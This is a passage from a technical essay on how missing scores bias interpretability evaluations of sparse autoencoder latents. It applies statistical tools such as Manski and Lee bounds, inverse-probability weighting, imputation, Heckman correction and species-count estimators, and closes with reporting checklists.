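The most cautious method assumes only that every missing score lies between the lowest and highest possible values, $a$ and $b$. If $p$ is the evaluated share and $\bar{Y}_1$ is the mean over scored latents, the mean over all latents must satisfy

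$$p\,\bar{Y}_1 + (1-p)\,a \;\le\; \bar{Y} \;\le\; p\,\bar{Y}_1 + (1-p)\,b$$

The lower limit gives every unscored latent the worst possible score, and the upper limit gives them all the best. The economist Charles Manski introduced these bounds in 1989 with the example of a survey of homeless people in which researchers could find only some of the participants six months later.

The range is $(1-p)(b-a)$ wide. Molinari (2020) stresses in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* that a larger sample does not narrow it unless a smaller share of the data is missing. Scoring 1,000 eligible latents instead of 128 makes $\bar{Y}_1$ more precise but leaves the width unchanged.

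In a real example, the corpus experiment of van der Ben and colleagues, 300 latents were drawn from a Pythia-160M dictionary and 2,000 from an Apertus-8B one, and the mean detection scores were around 0.67 and 0.69. It is unclear how many latents those means cover. The paper describes its evaluation set as the latents active in all four corpora, which would be 190 and 189. But it also lists 258 and 264 latents for the same experiment, the numbers active in at least one corpus. The table gives bounds under both readings, and for a narrower population of latents known to fire.

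| Model | Latents scored | Population | Worst-case bounds | Bounds if unscored latents average at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 190 | All 300 drawn | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| Pythia-160M | 258 | All 300 drawn | 0.58 to 0.72 | 0.65 to 0.72 |
| Pythia-160M | 190 | The 258 active in some corpus | 0.49 to 0.76 | 0.63 to 0.76 |
| Apertus-8B | 189 | All 2,000 drawn | 0.07 to 0.97 | 0.52 to 0.97 |
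| Apertus-8B | 264 | All 2,000 drawn | 0.09 to 0.96 | 0.53 to 0.96 |
| Apertus-8B | 189 | The 264 active in some corpus | 0.49 to 0.78 | 0.64 to 0.78 |

The worst-case bounds for all 2,000 Apertus latents rule out almost nothing. They are also hard to interpret, because an unknown number of the latents may be unable to fire and so have no score. Restricting the population to latents that are active in a particular corpus avoids that problem and gives a usable range, but it leaves out latents that fire only on other kinds of text.

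The last column assumes that unscored latents would do no worse, on average, than guessing. This is reasonable for detection, because a mean below 0.5 would require explanations that mislead the judge more often than they help. On SAEBench's unbalanced test, the equivalent floor is about 0.71. An evaluator could also assume that unscored latents do no better than scored ones, which would narrow the range in the first row to between 0.61 and 0.67. This second assumption is harder to defend, because Google DeepMind's results suggest that rarer latents may score higher.

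For a mean over firings, $1-p$ is the unscored latents' share of all firings. If that share is 1%, the bounds are only 0.01 wide, even if half the latents are unscored.

The method also bounds other summaries. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the range for the share of units below any threshold is as wide as the missing share. If 70% of latents have scores and 60% of those exceed 0.8, then between 42% and 72% of all latents exceed 0.8. Ablation effects have no maximum, so their mean has no upper bound, but their median does. If 70% of latents have measured effects, Molinari's formulas give a median effect across all latents between the 29th and 71st percentiles of the measured effects.

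Worst-case bounds are often too wide to support a conclusion. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the statistician William Cochran used such bounds for incomplete surveys in 1953 and abandoned them because the results were so conservative. Worst-case bounds do let readers see how much a narrower range depends on assumptions.

### Comparing two dictionaries by trimming

Comparing two dictionaries is even less certain, because the widths of their ranges add up. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) gives a way to get narrower bounds in a randomised study of Job Corps, a US training programme. Researchers can observe wages only for people with jobs, and the programme changed who had a job. Worst-case bounds on the programme's wage effect four years after the study began ran from −75% to +80%.

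Lee instead estimated the effect on people who would have had a job with or without the programme. His method assumes *monotonicity*, meaning that the programme can move people into jobs or out of them, but not both. If it raised employment, the employed people in the treatment group include some who would not otherwise have had jobs. Lee could calculate how many there were, but not who they were. Removing that many of the highest earners from the group gives the lowest possible mean wage for the rest, and removing that many of the lowest earners gives the highest. After allowing for sampling error, Lee could rule out effects below −3.7% and above 11.2%.

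The same reasoning can help compare two dictionaries when nobody can tell which latents correspond. Suppose dictionaries A and B each have one latent for each of the same 1,000 features. The benchmark scores 600 latents in A, with a mean of 0.80, and 800 in B, with a mean of 0.78. Monotonicity here means that every feature with a score in A also has one in B. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the evaluated shares, the fraction of B's scored latents to trim is

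$$q = \frac{s_B - s_A}{s_B} = \frac{0.8 - 0.6}{0.8} = 0.25$$

Suppose B's 800 scored latents form four groups of 200, with means of 0.60, 0.76, 0.84 and 0.92. Dropping the top group leaves a mean of 0.73, and dropping the bottom group leaves 0.84. On the features scored in both dictionaries, B is therefore somewhere between 0.07 behind A and 0.04 ahead. B is 0.02 behind on the published means, but we cannot tell from these data which dictionary is better.

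The width of the bounds depends on the difference between the two evaluated shares, not on how many scores are missing. At week 90 of the Job Corps study, wages were missing for about 54% of people, but Lee's bounds on the effect were 4.2% and 4.3%. If two dictionaries have nearly equal evaluated shares and monotonicity holds, readers can compare their published means on the shared features with little trimming.

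Monotonicity can easily fail for SAEs. A feature's latent may fire often in A, while in B more specific latents absorb most of its firings and leave it below the minimum. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, gives an example in which only 2.5% of the population breaks the assumption, yet Lee's bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46 and exclude the true effect of zero. Okamoto's version requires only that at least 95% of units observed without the treatment would also be observed with it, and that the exceptions be unrelated to the outcome. It trims slightly more and gives bounds of −0.04 to 1.53, which include zero.

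*Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) also relaxes the assumption, by letting its direction differ between groups that the analyst can identify from other variables. For example, B might score more of the latents that fire on code, while A scores more of those that fire on poetry.

Lee also describes bounds by Zhang and Rubin that don't require monotonicity if the two evaluated shares add up to more than 1. In the invented example they add up to 1.4, so at least 400 features must have scores in both dictionaries. If A's 600 scored latents form three equal groups with means of 0.66, 0.82 and 0.92, the bounds put B between 0.19 behind A and 0.14 ahead.

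All these versions work only if the two dictionaries represent the same features. If a larger dictionary has eleven latents for San Francisco and a smaller one has one, the shares are of different populations and the trimming fraction is wrong. If the evaluator can match the latents, trimming is unnecessary, because the evaluator can directly compare the features that have scores in both dictionaries.

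### Weighting by the chance of being scored

An evaluator who controls which latents to score can get a single estimate instead of a range. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) showed how to do this for surveys in which some people are more likely to be sampled than others. If latent $i$ has a known chance $\pi_i$ of being scored, each scored latent gets a weight of $1/\pi_i$:

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \text{ scored}} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i}$$

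*Inverse-probability weighting* weights each scored latent by the inverse of its chance of being scored, so a latent with a 1% chance counts as 100 latents. The easiest way to apply it to a dictionary is to divide the latents into bands by firing frequency and score a random sample from each band. In a hypothetical dictionary, 50,000 latents fire at least 20 times in 100 million tokens, and the evaluator scores 200 from each band.

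| Firings in 100 million tokens | Latents | Scored | Weight | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 20,000 | 200 | 100 | 0.84 |
| 100 to 999 | 15,000 | 200 | 75 | 0.80 |
| 20 to 99 | 5,000 | 200 | 25 | 0.62 |

The unweighted mean of the 800 scores is 0.76, but it gives the rarest latents too much influence. The weighted mean is 0.794. A benchmark that required 20 firings in 2 million tokens would cover roughly the top two bands and give a mean of 0.82.

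This stratified design loses almost no precision. If scores in each band have a standard deviation of 0.15, the weighted mean has a standard error of about 0.006, the same as for a simple random sample of 800. The simple sample would include only about 80 latents from the rarest band, so the stratified sample estimates their mean score more precisely. The evaluator can also use the same scores to estimate the mean over firings by multiplying each weight by the latent's firing frequency.

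Weighting cannot recover latents that never fire on the corpus, or that fire too seldom to score. Their chance of being scored is zero, which violates positivity, so no scored latent can represent them. The evaluator can still bound their contribution to the overall mean. Suppose another 5,000 latents in the invented dictionary fire fewer than 20 times. If they would average between 0.5 and 1, combining that range with the precise estimate for the other 50,000 puts the mean over all 55,000 between 0.77 and 0.81.

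Weighting can also make the bias worse if a latent's chance of being scored depends on the score it would get. In the earlier hypothetical dictionary of 1,000 latents, the evaluator scored only half of the rare ones, mostly clear ones, which raised the apparent share of clear latents from 50% to 60%. Giving each scored rare latent a weight of 2 raises it further, to 65%, because the scored rare latents then also stand in for the dropped ones, which were less often clear.

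### Filling in the missing scores

*Multiple imputation*, developed by Rubin, predicts each missing score instead of reweighting the others. The analyst fits a model to the scored latents, perhaps using firing frequency and peak activation, and draws a plausible score for each unscored latent. The draw includes random error, so that the filled-in scores vary as much as real ones would. The analyst repeats the process $m$ times and averages the $m$ means. The variance of the result is

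$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

where $W$ is the usual sampling variance and $B$ is the variance between the $m$ means. Suppose five rounds give means of 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, and each has a standard error of 0.005. The combined estimate is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.009. Filling each gap just once would hide nearly half of that uncertainty.

Imputation can use more information than a few frequency bands, but it usually assumes that scores are missing at random given the variables in the model. Under a hard cutoff, it must also extrapolate. Suppose scores average 0.76 for latents with 10,000 firings, 0.80 for those with 1,000 and 0.83 for those with 200. A straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts 0.87 for latents with 20 firings. If most latents that rare are noise and would average 0.60, no observed score would reveal the error. The formula for $T$ doesn't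 account for this error, so the result can look precise even when it is badly wrong.

### Heckman's selection model

Heckman's 1979 method tries to correct for selection that depends on the missing score itself. It uses one equation for the score and another for whether the latent gets one:

$$Y_i = x_i\beta + U_i, \qquad \text{scored if } w_i\gamma + V_i \ge 0$$

Here $x_i$ and $w_i$ are known properties of the latent, and $U_i$ and $V_i$ are unknown influences. If these influences are jointly normal, with correlation $\rho$, and $V_i$ has a standard deviation of 1, then the expected score of a latent that passes is

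$$E[Y_i \mid \text{scored}] = x_i\beta + \rho\,\sigma_U\,\frac{\phi(w_i\gamma)}{\Phi(w_i\gamma)}$$

where $\sigma_U$ is the standard deviation of $U_i$, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The last term is the selection bias. If every latent has a 70% chance of being scored, $\rho$ is 0.3 and $\sigma_U$ is 0.15, the bias is 0.022. The analyst estimates the selection equation first, calculates the ratio $\phi/\Phi$ for each latent, and includes it in the regression for the score.

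The method requires a variable that affects whether a latent gets a score but has no direct effect on the score. Without one, the correction depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distributions. Lee rejected the method for Job Corps because every variable that predicted employment, such as education or criminal history, could also affect wages. The same problem arises with SAEs, because firing frequency, peak activation and layer all affect whether a latent gets a score but may also be related to how interpretable it is. The choice of corpus doesn't work either, since van der Ben and colleagues found that it affects the scores.

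An evaluator could create a suitable variable by randomly assigning each latent to a search of either 2 million or 20 million tokens. The larger search would help more latents pass without changing what they represent. But it would also find stronger examples, which are easier to judge, so the evaluator would have to select examples in a way that does not depend on the amount of text. However, an evaluator who has run the larger search for some latents could use it for all of them.

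Heckman's model is also a poor match for a minimum-firing rule, because nothing random affects whether a latent passes once its firing count is known. The model suits failed explanations better, because an explanation can fail for one latent and succeed for another with the same firing record.

### How bad would the missing scores have to be?

*Tipping-point analysis* calculates which values of the missing scores would overturn a result, and leaves readers to judge whether those values are plausible. In an earlier example, dictionary A had 5% of its latents unscored and a reported mean of 0.80, and dictionary B had 50% unscored and a reported mean of 0.83. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the means of the unscored latents, B is ahead over all latents only if

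$$u_B > 0.69 + 0.1\,u_A$$

If A's unscored latents average 0.50, B's must average more than 0.74 for B to rank above A. If A's average 0.90, that threshold rises only to 0.78. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the unscored half of B's latents.

The same calculation is more reassuring for the two Gemma Scope dictionaries that Chanin scored. The one with 65,000 latents had a mean score of 0.839, and the one with 16,000 had 0.820. If 8% of the larger dictionary's latents went unscored, the share implied by the earlier lognormal estimate, and none of the smaller one's did, the missing latents would have to average about 0.60 or less to erase the larger dictionary's lead. A judge that always answered "inactive" would score about 0.71 on latents that rare, so missing scores alone probably did not create the ranking. They could still exaggerate the lead, which would shrink from 0.019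 to 0.009 if the missing latents averaged 0.71.

Tipping-point analysis requires the evaluated shares but no model of why scores are missing. It assumes that every unscored latent has a score, so analysts have to remove permanently dead latents first or the missing share will be too large.

### Finding more examples

Running the SAE on more text is the most direct remedy for latents that can fire but rarely do. This run accounts for most of the added compute, because the compute-intensive explanation and judging steps are needed only for the latents in the sample.

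A larger corpus changes which latents qualify as well as how precisely they are measured. Noël separated these effects in a test of how much the reliability coefficient improved with shared tokens. On Gemma-3-1B, the improvement grew from 0.046 to 0.362 as the corpus grew from 96 to 1,536 sequences. It grew only to 0.176 among the 32 latents that qualified at every size, so more than half of the growth came from the change in which latents qualified. On Gemma-2-2B, the improvement grew from 0.082 to 0.186 overall, but only to 0.110 among the 62 latents that qualified throughout. Evaluators who enlarge a corpus should therefore report results both for all eligible latents and for the original ones.

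Searching for relevant text takes less compute than processing more text at random. If a latent has fired three times, each time in a maritime insurance contract, the evaluator can run the SAE on thousands of similar contracts. But the latent may also fire on other kinds of text that nobody thought to search. The explanation then looks more accurate than it is, because the examples all come from the kind of text it describes. If the evaluator knows each passage's probability of selection, weighting passages by the inverse of that probability can correct the mix, but only for kinds of text that could have been selected.

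Generated text has a similar weakness. Passages that a language model writes to fit an explanation can show that a latent fails to fire where it should, but they are unlikely to reveal that it also fires on text the explanation doesn't cover. An evaluator can also search for an input that maximises the encoder's output for one latent. If the search succeeds, the latent is not permanently dead. A failed search doesn't prove that the latent is dead, because it may have missed a suitable input. If the search finds only nonsense tokens, they provide little evidence of how the latent behaves on real text.

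### Estimating how many latents could still fire

An evaluator can estimate how many more latents a larger corpus would reveal before running it, with the methods ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed. These methods rely on the number of species seen only once or twice, because a high number suggests that others were missed.

Let $f_1$ be the number of latents that fired exactly once, $f_2$ the number that fired exactly twice, and $M$ the total number of firings. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next firing comes from a latent not yet seen is $f_1/M$. Chao's estimate, published in 1984, gives an approximate minimum for the number of latents that can fire but have not:

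$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Suppose an evaluator runs a dictionary with an L0 of 50 on 10 million tokens, which produces 500 million firings. Of the dictionary's latents, 4,000 never fire, 600 fire once and 300 fire twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next firing comes from an unseen latent is about one in 830,000, so the unseen latents hardly affect a mean over firings. Chao's formula implies that at least 600 of the 4,000 silent latents are rare rather than dead, and the other 3,400 could be either.

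A related formula, by Good and Toulmin, predicts how many new latents would fire if the evaluator doubled the corpus:

$$f_1 - f_2 + f_3 - f_4 + \cdots$$

If 200 latents fired three times, 150 fired four times, and the counts keep falling in the same way, about 420 more latents should fire in another 10 million tokens. The evaluator can then decide whether they justify running those tokens, though most would fire only once or twice and still miss a minimum of 20 firings.

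These estimates assume that firings are independent, but a latent may fire forty times in one document and nowhere else. Counting documents instead of tokens reduces this problem. The estimates also apply only to more text of the same kind, so they cannot predict how many silent latents would fire in another language. Nor can they count true features that have no latent in the dictionary.

### What an evaluation should publish

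Two checklists from 2026 would make SAE evaluations easier to compare. Van der Ben and colleagues pair theirs with a stability check, in which the evaluator repeats the scoring with different random examples. Score reliability should be at least 0.5, and the lists of top latents should overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance. The check can reveal noisy scores, but not selection bias if every run leaves out the same latents.

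Under Noël's protocol for ablation tests, researchers report where they measured each latent and at how many tokens, divide each effect by the size of the intervention, exclude special tokens, and give the range of results across different training choices. His appendices add further items, including the sampling scheme.

Clinical trial reports usually include a participant flow diagram, as the CONSORT guidelines recommend. It shows how many people the researchers considered, how many they excluded and why, and how many in each treatment group dropped out or entered the final analysis. Neither SAE checklist includes the equivalent counts.

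| Information | van der Ben and colleagues | Noël | Trial flow diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the examples or measurements | Corpus and sampling method | Token positions | No |
| Variation between repeated evaluations | Number of draws and a stability measure | Range over training choices | No |
| Units considered at the start | No | No | Yes |
| Units lost at each stage, with reasons | No | No | Yes, for each group |
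| Units in the final analysis | No | No | Yes, for each group |

An error in Noël's code shows why evaluators should also publish the identity of each latent. His program originally sampled from the latents that were active in every dictionary. When that list changed by a single latent, a rerun drew an almost entirely different sample. He once compared two corpus sizes using samples that shared only 7 of 240 latents, so a difference between samples looked like an effect of corpus size. He now samples from a fixed list of latent numbers, and his code blocks comparisons between files that share fewer than 80% of their latents.

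This example flow table compares two dictionaries using invented numbers. The bounds cover latents that fired at least once and assume that the unscored ones would have an average score between 0.5 and 1.

| Stage | 16,000-latent dictionary | 65,000-latent dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Never fired | 10 | 60 |
| Fired fewer than 20 times | 20 | 100 |
| Explanation failed | 10 | 20 |
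| Scored | 960 | 820 |
| Mean over scored latents | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Bounds on the mean over latents that fired | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.78 to 0.84 |

The bounds overlap, so the published lead of 0.02 does not settle which dictionary has the higher mean. The evaluator should therefore also report the tipping point, which is 0.62 here. If the unscored latents would have the same average score in both dictionaries, the larger dictionary has the higher mean only if that average is above 0.62. Publishing the number of latents and the mean score in each frequency band would also let readers recalculate the result for the latents they care about, such as rare ones for a safety auditor.
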